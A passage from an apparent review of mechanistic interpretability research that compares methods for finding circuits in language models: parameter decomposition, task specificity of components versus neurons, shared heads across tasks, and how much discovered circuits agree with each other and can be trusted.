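with the paths through other subcomponents blocked, so that the edge measures only a direct effect. The result is an attribution graph of subcomponents, which records only influence. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish this from a computational graph, which would also specify the function that turns the inputs of each node into its output. Nobody can calculate the model's prediction from their attribution graphs without running the model.

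Two different computations can have the same attribution graph. Suppose a neuron's inputs, a and b, are both 1, and it outputs a + b − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is 1, and the slope with respect to each input is 1, so the graph has two edges of weight 1. The edges would be the same if the neuron output a + b. But removing either input would reduce the output to 0 in the first case and only halve it in the second.

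Gradient-based estimates of the influence itself can also be wrong. If a head splits its attention between two positions and one scores 8 higher than the other, the higher-scoring position gets an attention weight of 0.9997. The slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0003, so multiplying it by 8 gives an estimated contribution of less than 0.003. Removing the cause of the difference would lower the weight by about 0.5.

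To explain what subcomponents compute, as well as which ones influence each other, researchers need to describe how they interact at the MLP's neurons, where the output can depend on many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated which MLP subcomponents affect the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong interactions occurred within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with almost everything. This gives some hope that the functions are manageable, but the estimate doesn't measure how much the interactions affect the model's output.

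### Editing and larger models

A subcomponent is part of the weights, so researchers can edit the model by changing the subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction so that it promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way to train a small change to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result shows that such an edit can work but not that it usually will.

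The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Later work is less encouraging about the results and the resources required. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey argue that decomposing a large model requires vast amounts of computation. Their alternative recovers only the subcomponents that process chosen inputs and groups everything else into one large piece.

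Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single matrices from larger models and compared it with their own method, which learns features and weight pieces together. Each feature is paired with a weight piece that is switched on only when the feature is active. Training requires the features to rebuild the residual stream and the active pieces to rebuild the matrix's output. VPD instead learns from the model's final predictions, which may be many layers after the matrix.

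Interpretability was measured by how well a language model could find the odd one out among five passages, four where one piece was active and one where a different piece was. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and weight pieces together | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Single-layer transcoder, treated as a set of weight pieces | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
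| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Tuning may explain some of this. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD is very sensitive to the penalty on importance, and Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models. However, Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty automatically and report that their conclusions still held. Until someone uses VPD to get readable subcomponents from a larger model, its results apply only to small models.

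The new method is readable partly because it drops two of VPD's four requirements. Its pieces need not add up to the original matrix, and the inactive ones need not be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. The pieces can still be useful for editing. In Qwen, removing pieces chosen for one feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random pieces did. The figure for VPD was 0.9. But the case for treating the new method's pieces as parts of the original computation is weaker than it is for VPD's, and closer to the case for trusting a transcoder.

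Cao and colleagues also applied their method to every weight matrix in GPT-2 small and found pieces that fit the indirect object identification circuit. In induction head 5.5, a query piece responds to names and a key piece responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction attention. Output pieces from head 5.5 and duplicate token head 3.0 then feed S-inhibition head 8.6, as in the circuit whose nodes are whole heads. However, the key piece in head 5.5 marks that a token follows a name, but not which name. In a sentence with two names, the head has to tell them apart, so even a rank-one piece can be too coarse a node.

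## Six tasks, with circuits of components, neurons and features

Most of the cases so far concern one task at a time, so they can't show whether a circuit belongs to its task or would turn up for almost any task. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples of each task to find the circuits. The models are Qwen3-4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks are:

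- adding two two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"
- indirect object identification
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt
- answering easy school science questions, from a test called ARC
- answering hard ones from the same test

They searched for each circuit among the components (attention heads and whole MLP layers), and then among the hidden neurons of the MLP layers.

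### Consistency and specificity

A circuit is consistent if the same nodes recur across examples of its task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani measured both in three steps:

1. Score every node on every example and keep the top 10%, which gives one circuit per example.
2. Form the task's circuit, S, from the nodes that appear in at least half of these example circuits.
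3. Set the activations of S to zero and measure the model's accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.

Consistency is then the average, over all the examples, of

reuse = (nodes of the example's circuit that are in S) / (all nodes of the example's circuit)

and specificity is the difference between two drops in accuracy on a task A:

specificity gap = (drop from removing A's circuit) − (average drop from removing each other task's circuit)

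If an example's circuit has 20 nodes and 15 of them are in S, its reuse is 75%. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points.

Removing many nodes damages a model whichever nodes they are. Li and Subramani therefore also removed a random set from outside the circuit, meant to match it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP layers:

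necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

They scored the nodes with two attribution methods, relevance patching (RelP) and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Arora and colleagues used RelP to find small circuits of neurons. EAP-IG averages slopes, much as Marks and colleagues did for features.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
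|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Components recur across examples but hardly distinguish one task from another, while neurons vary across examples but do distinguish tasks. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlap, except for those of the two science tests.

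However, high reuse does not mean that the circuit performs its task well. Li and Subramani followed OLMo 2 1B through its training and found that its components were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on several of the tasks, and became less consistent afterward.

### Two exceptions: addition and indirect object identification

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani split the two component circuits into shared nodes and nodes exclusive to one task. For this comparison, they used stricter versions of the circuits, with only the components that appeared in every example. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared nodes did the most damage, and removing the nodes exclusive to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

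Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to it reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. So a component can be fairly specific to a task, at least when that task needs something the others don't.

The neuron circuit for indirect object identification is an exception, because removing its neurons did not change accuracy on the task. This is not very surprising, because the neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which are the main components GPT-2 uses for this task. The examples also contain different names, so neurons that respond to particular names will rarely appear in as many as half of the example circuits.

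### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani repeated the study in Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 features per layer from public SAEs of the residual stream. They left the error terms in place when they removed features.

The features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, with average reuse of 17.3% against 9.4%. Most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap, this time as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Dictionaries four times as large did not raise reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

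The feature circuits averaged 226 nodes, about a tenth of the neuron circuits' average of 2,242. Some of this difference comes from the method: a feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the two inputs, so the top 10% is drawn from a much smaller pool. Even so, removing a tenth as many units did similar damage. However, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits for subject–verb agreement.

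The result for indirect object identification helps explain the low consistency. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

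We should expect roughly this result if the dictionary has different features for different names. A head that copies any name is the same node in every example, whereas a feature for "Mary" can recur only in examples that contain Mary. Low reuse may therefore reflect differences in the examples' content rather than in how the model solves them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could merge the name features into one node and check whether it recurs and predicts the same interventions.

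### Two attribution methods, two sets of circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often produce circuits with different nodes for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. For components, the overlap averaged 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task and 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

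The methods also tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, while attention heads made up more than half of the nodes in the RelP circuits.

A similar difference appears in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six discovery methods on indirect object identification. Three methods from the same family as EAP-IG recovered 60–67% of 15 heads known from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Contextual decomposition, which Hsu and colleagues had used successfully to rank heads, also produced a faithful circuit, but its top 15 nodes were the model's 12 MLP layers and three heads that were not among the 15 known heads. Chen and colleagues, using several search methods, likewise found little overlap between good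 circuits for one task.

Some of the disagreement comes from the threshold for keeping nodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that importance scores vary from input to input even when they are calculated exactly. When a method averages these scores and keeps the nodes above a threshold, small fluctuations can produce different circuits. A measure of overlap that gives more weight to important nodes might find a stable core that simple overlap misses.

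The contrast between components and neurons also holds with RelP, but the numbers for components are hard to interpret. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes from gaps of about 13 points in each Gemma model and about zero in the Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma, then, whether components look specific depends on the method. RelP's component circuits also have a necessity of only 0.11, so removing them is not much worse than removing a random set, which leaves them little chance to show specificity.

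### Too coarse, too fine, or shared for a reason

Li and Subramani's first interpretation is that components are too coarse to isolate what a task needs, while neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. If two tasks use different features in the same MLP layer, their component circuits will both include that layer even if the tasks are unrelated.

This is plausible for MLP layers, but the experiment changes the share of nodes in the circuit as well as their size. The neuron circuits contain about 1% of the neurons, while the component circuits contain the top 10% of components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so that is 24 nodes, and the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Removing nearly every MLP layer would damage almost any task, so we learn little from the damage to all six. We also can't compare this circuit with a properly matched random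 set, because only two MLP layers are outside it.

Circuit size seems to matter. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG, and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

A fairer comparison would adjust the circuits so that removing each one did the same amount of damage to its own task, then measure the damage to the other tasks. It would also compare MLP layers with their neurons and test attention heads separately, because the study has no finer unit for the heads.

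The other reading is that the overlap is a real finding about the models. Tasks may share components because training produces general machinery, and reusing it could help a model generalize. Li and Subramani looked at the 17 components that all six EAP-IG circuits share in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen are MLP layers, half of the model's total, and they did not analyse what those layers do. The other three are heads:

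| Head | Where it attends from the last token |
|---|---|
| 4.10 | Mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as idle heads often do |
| 9.21 | Partly to the start, and partly to the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions |
| 15.18 | Mainly to the prompt, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in indirect object identification |

Head 15.18 appears in six circuits, but it could have the same function in all of them or a different one in each. It might have the general function of finding the words that matter to the question, in which case it belongs in every circuit and splitting it would add nothing. It could also copy different kinds of information through different directions. Attention patterns from 16 prompts per task aren't enough to establish that it has a single function.

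*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) argues for testing whether the heads found for one task also work for another, instead of measuring the overlap between lists of heads. It studies heads involved in contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different types of relation returned different heads, but the interventions repeatedly contained a general part that transferred between types.

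### Shared heads as evidence of a shared algorithm

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied such a test to two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, indirect object identification and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to choose one item from the text and copy it.

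They traced both circuits by path patching. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads. They differ mainly in the middle, where the circuit for names has inhibition heads and the one for colours has three "content gatherer" heads. Inhibition heads steer the movers' attention away from certain tokens, while content gatherer heads collect information about the object in the question and steer the movers' attention towards certain tokens.

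GPT-2 Medium always output one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a negative mover head, which in this model lowers the score of the wrong name.

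| Heads they redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The accuracy alone is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, because the researchers used the right answer to decide which colours to suppress, and the negative mover, for example, lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The mover heads' response is more informative. After the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The circuit for names predicts this, although the text contained no names.

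Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) similarly found overlapping circuits for related operations on strings of text. Li and Subramani object that such studies do not separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they also traced two less similar tasks. The circuit for names contained only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming capital cities, all four of them mover heads. Tasks therefore do not all need these heads equally.

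The two studies also count different components. Merullo and colleagues patched only paths between heads in their two main circuits and let the MLP layers respond, so their 78% overlap includes no MLP layers. Much of the overlap Li and Subramani found is in MLP layers. Both results can be true if related tasks share particular heads while nearly all tasks share much of the MLP computation.

Even heads may not be the right unit for describing what the tasks share. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the names task (four movers and a negative mover) behaved the same way on the colour task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can share an operation without relying on the same heads.

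### Letting one search choose the grain

The studies above choose the kind of node before the search begins. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single search that can remove a whole attention or MLP layer, a single head, a hidden neuron, or one coordinate of an attention or MLP layer's output.

Each unit has a mask between 0 and 1 that mixes its activations on the original and altered inputs, much as in Ahmad and colleagues' search over singular directions. Training adjusts all the masks together to minimize

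loss = (1 − λ)(KL divergence from the model + margin penalty) + λ(penalty for units kept)

The margin penalty applies when the right answer does not beat the wrong one by a set amount, and λ determines how strongly the search favours small circuits. After the search, every mask becomes 0 or 1. Removing a larger unit also removes everything inside it, so an MLP layer with a mask of 0 keeps none of its neurons.

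The table shows what remained of GPT-2 small for three tasks. Ahmad and colleagues also studied one of these, the pronoun task, which is a choice between "he" and "she".

| Task | Heads kept, of 144 | MLP layers kept, of 12 | Hidden neurons kept, of 36,864 | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 3 | 3,291 | 98.4% | 0.337 |
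| Greater-than | 9 | 6 | 3,366 | 99.2% | 0.048 |

Two methods that prune edges between components kept every MLP layer on all three tasks, so the new search removed much that they kept. On indirect object identification, however, the better of the two matched the model's probabilities more closely than the new search did, with a KL divergence of 0.169.

For greater-than, the search found a circuit close to the one Hanna and colleagues found by hand. It kept the same four MLP layers, 8 to 11, and added layers 0 and 1. It kept about 9% of the hidden neurons, which supports the earlier finding that most neurons contribute little to the comparison.

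The circuit for indirect object identification is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because the search removed all the attention in layer 8, including S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are central to Wang and colleagues' account. Other heads may be able to replace them, or the altered sentences may still supply some of the information these heads normally write. The margin penalty adds to the uncertainty because it rewards a circuit for getting the answer right as well as for behaving like the model.

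The choice of grain also depends partly on the search's penalties. Haider and colleagues rescaled these so that units of different sizes count comparably, and a different balance could favour different units. Their result for greater-than in GPT-2 XL suggests that this matters. The search kept attention in only four of 48 layers, but kept all 25 heads in each. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localized. But the larger model seems unlikely to need 100 heads for a comparison that the smaller one can do with nine, so the search may have kept whole layers without finding which of their heads matter.

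In Llama 3.2 1B, five searches from different random starting points kept nearly the same heads and layers for indirect object identification. This agreement shows stability of the search rather than consistency across examples. Haider and colleagues did not test whether removing one task's circuit leaves performance on the other tasks intact. The search chooses only among units aligned with the model's own coordinates, so it could not find a direction that combines many coordinates, such as the grammatical number direction that Yao and colleagues found in the output of an attention head.

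## Copying tokens: different circuits that compute the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model handles inputs differently when a search returns different circuits for them. The task always requires the same computation, copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and only the frequency of the tokens varies.

Each 21-token prompt consists of five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens, and the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and, in four conditions, drew all the tokens in a prompt from one band. A fifth, control condition drew from all four bands, favouring common words. They ran three searches per condition, each with new prompts, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,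 which gave 75 circuits.

The search algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph of attention heads and MLP layers and tries to remove one edge at a time. To remove an edge, it gives the receiving component the sender's output from a corrupted prompt, where random tokens replace the five repeated ones. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out.

### Different edges, similar accuracy

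The first comparison measures structural overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The second runs each circuit on the other conditions' prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5 | 76.3 | 42 | 39 |
| 160M | 58.9 | 55.7 | 92 | 90 |
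| 410M | 44.6 | 43.0 | 96 | 95 |
| 1B | 47.8 | 46.5 | 93 | 90 |
| 1.4B | 38.5 | 36.6 | 88 | 86 |

The band does affect which edges the search keeps, since circuits for the same band overlap slightly more in every model. But repeating the search on new prompts from the same band changes the circuit far more than changing the band does. Accuracy hardly depends on where a circuit came from. (The 70M model is bad at the task even when intact, so its results are less informative.)

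The averages partly hide an exception in the 1.4B model, where circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. These circuits are therefore not fully interchangeable. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the search kept more edges for rarer words. This is plausible, since a larger circuit can use the same mechanism more reliably.

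### A core shared by most conditions

The edges that appear in all five conditions are not enough to perform the task. In the 1.4B model, they reach only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M.

For example, suppose a model can send some information by route A or route B, and either is enough. The search removes whichever route it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the other. If it keeps A in three conditions and B in two, the edges common to all five include neither route, so the model fails at the task with only those edges. The edges found in at least three conditions include A, which works in every condition.

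The shared edges also fit earlier findings on copying. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attend like induction heads belong to the core common to all five conditions. The edges found in only one condition more often involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. Only 1–2% of these edges appeared in all three searches for their condition.

To test whether a band's extra edges are specialized, Makou and colleagues added them to the common core and calculated

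transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own condition. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the edges' own condition and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Adding random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Efficiency in the other models was between 81% and 96%.

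The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but this is probably wrong. In all five models, adding them closes the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The researchers more likely added every edge in the full circuit that was outside the common core. If so, the test compares whole circuits, and it still supports the conclusion that they transfer well.

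Circuits kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set missing activations to zero, which they take as a sign that the ablation method caused it. This evidence is weak for the larger models, because their circuits barely work under zero ablation.

### Swapping internal states

The third comparison used the full model instead of the circuits. Makou and colleagues ran the model on a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from another band's prompt. If the bands represent the answer in the same way, the model should output the second prompt's target. At the best layer, each of the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points when both prompts came from the same band.

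This test is less demanding than it sounds because, in the 160M and 410M models, the best layer was the last one, where the residual stream already almost determines the output. A successful swap there shows that the bands end up with answers in the same format, but gives little evidence about how earlier layers found them. The transfer results are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

Frequency does affect the computation in one way. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled later for rare words (78–90% of the model's depth) than for common words (61–72%). The extracted circuits reproduce this delay, but a list of their edges would not reveal it.

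### A control with two mechanisms

The tests might have found no specialization because they cannot detect it. To check, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Two prompts that differ only in that first token can have different answers.

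Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the table, and removing the MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules used different components.

| | Two rules in the small models | Frequency bands in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 78.9% | 38.5–79.5% |
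| Overlap between conditions | 21.1% | 36.6–76.3% |
| Transfer efficiency | −6% | 81–97% |

Edges for one rule did not help with the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms. But this was an easy case, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP layers. The control does not show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components in a large pretrained model.

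### The same result for agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated the structural and transfer comparisons on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Each model chose between "is" and "are" after two nouns, one singular and one plural, with the first as the subject. The nouns came from different frequency bands. Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across the three bands with words of matching length, and the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model.

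Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger this time. In four of the five models, circuits for common nouns transferred better to rarer nouns than circuits for rarer nouns did to common ones. This supports the view that the one-sided transfer in the copying task came from the sizes of those circuits rather than from a general difference between rare and common words.

### Testing by nodes or by edges

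Once a search has chosen edges, researchers can test the circuit in two ways. An edge-level test keeps only those edges. A source-level test, as Makou and colleagues call it, keeps every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one chosen edge.

Suppose the chosen edges run from A to B, from B to the output, and from D to the output. The full model also has an edge from A to D, which the search left out. When they receive the information from A, B adds 1 to the answer's score and D adds 3. In the edge-level test, D receives corrupted input from A, so the score is 1. The source-level test also keeps the edge from A to D, so the score is 4.

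In the copying task, the core common to all five conditions had an edge-level accuracy of about 12% in the 1.4B model. Its accuracy on the source-level test was 85 points higher, at about 97%. In the 70M model the difference was 22 points. A researcher who used only the source-level test would think the common core was almost a complete circuit, even though it lacks connections the task needs.

Makou and colleagues call this inflation, which is fair if the claim is about edges. If the claim is only that certain components can do the task when they communicate freely, the source-level test is appropriate. Problems arise when researchers test the nodes and then interpret the edges between them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit for indirect object identification by its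 edges but tested it by its nodes.

A finer test can give a higher score. For that circuit, Miller and colleagues got a higher percentage of the logit difference with edge-level ablation, perhaps because it also removes connections that work against the right answer. They also found that no two of seven earlier circuit studies used the same method, so the published scores are hard to compare.

### Shared nodes, different edges

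The two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for indirect object identification share 64.2% of their nodes but only 4.1% of their edges. Across nine tasks, node overlap was 49–93% and edge overlap was 4–11%. The higher node overlap doesn't by itself show that the nodes are more certain than the connections. In the two indirect object identification circuits, most of it comes from including so many nodes: the circuits contain 68% and 73% of all the nodes in the graph, and two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

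Even arbitrary details of a search can change which edges end up in the circuit. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering has no significance. When Chen and colleagues varied this order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 were common to all of them. Twenty runs of another method, which penalized reusing edges, produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% and only 11 edges in common.

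They extracted a circuit with only three of those 11 edges, which run from the input to MLP layer 0, from MLP layer 0 to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. This is surprising because head 10.7 normally lowers the score of the right name.

McDougall and colleagues found that the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, which suggests how the three-edge circuit gets the answer. In that circuit, nothing reaches the head's query or keys, so it attends equally to every position available to it. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should suppress "John" more. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer differently from the model, and its accuracy is not evidence of how the model chooses the name.

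Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is necessary, since removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they barred a search from using all three, it found no good circuit for the mixed sentences, though it found one for each order of the names. Success on a single order is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name.

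They also offer a proof that such alternatives should exist. There are so many possible subgraphs that two very different ones must have almost the same effect on the output, and if the difference is small enough, they give the same answers. The proof assumes that the effects of edges add together. It also treats GPT-2 small as having 156 removable parts, which allows fewer than 2¹⁵³ subgraphs of any one size. That is too few to guarantee a match on more than about 150 sentences, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

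### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every possible circuit in very small networks, so their results did not depend on a search method. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed this perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

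For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we set the boundary at 1.5, it computes "and". Both descriptions fit the activations, and we can interpret later neurons to suit either.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that the problem is worse in networks with a lot of spare capacity. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Many of these circuits may differ only by edges that hardly matter, but in their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than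 one explanation.

### What non-uniqueness means for the right nodes

If several circuits pass the same test, passing it cannot show that any one of them has the right nodes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control a network. It matters more for explaining how the network normally works, as the three-edge circuit illustrates.

Different sets of nodes don't always mean different mechanisms, though. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied questions with a hidden middle step, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model must identify Simba before answering "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the middle step. This made the model prefer the middle step in 28 of 32 cases across three models.

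Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preference. But the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so each subset may simply have pushed the same total past a threshold. A single node for that total could replace both subsets without losing much. The same applies to the copying circuits if their alternative edges carry the same information to the same place.

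Makou and colleagues recommend running several searches, keeping the edges that most of them find, and testing each circuit on every condition before claiming that the model uses different mechanisms. This removes many accidental details, but it can still favour one of two equally good routes if most searches find that one.

They also did not test whether features inside components specialize. Their nodes are whole heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries everything that one component sends to another, at every token position. The same edge could carry different features for rare and common words, much as the same heads carry different signals for different name orders in indirect object identification. Feature circuits could also have more interchangeable parts than component circuits, since a dictionary may split one signal into several features that do the same job.
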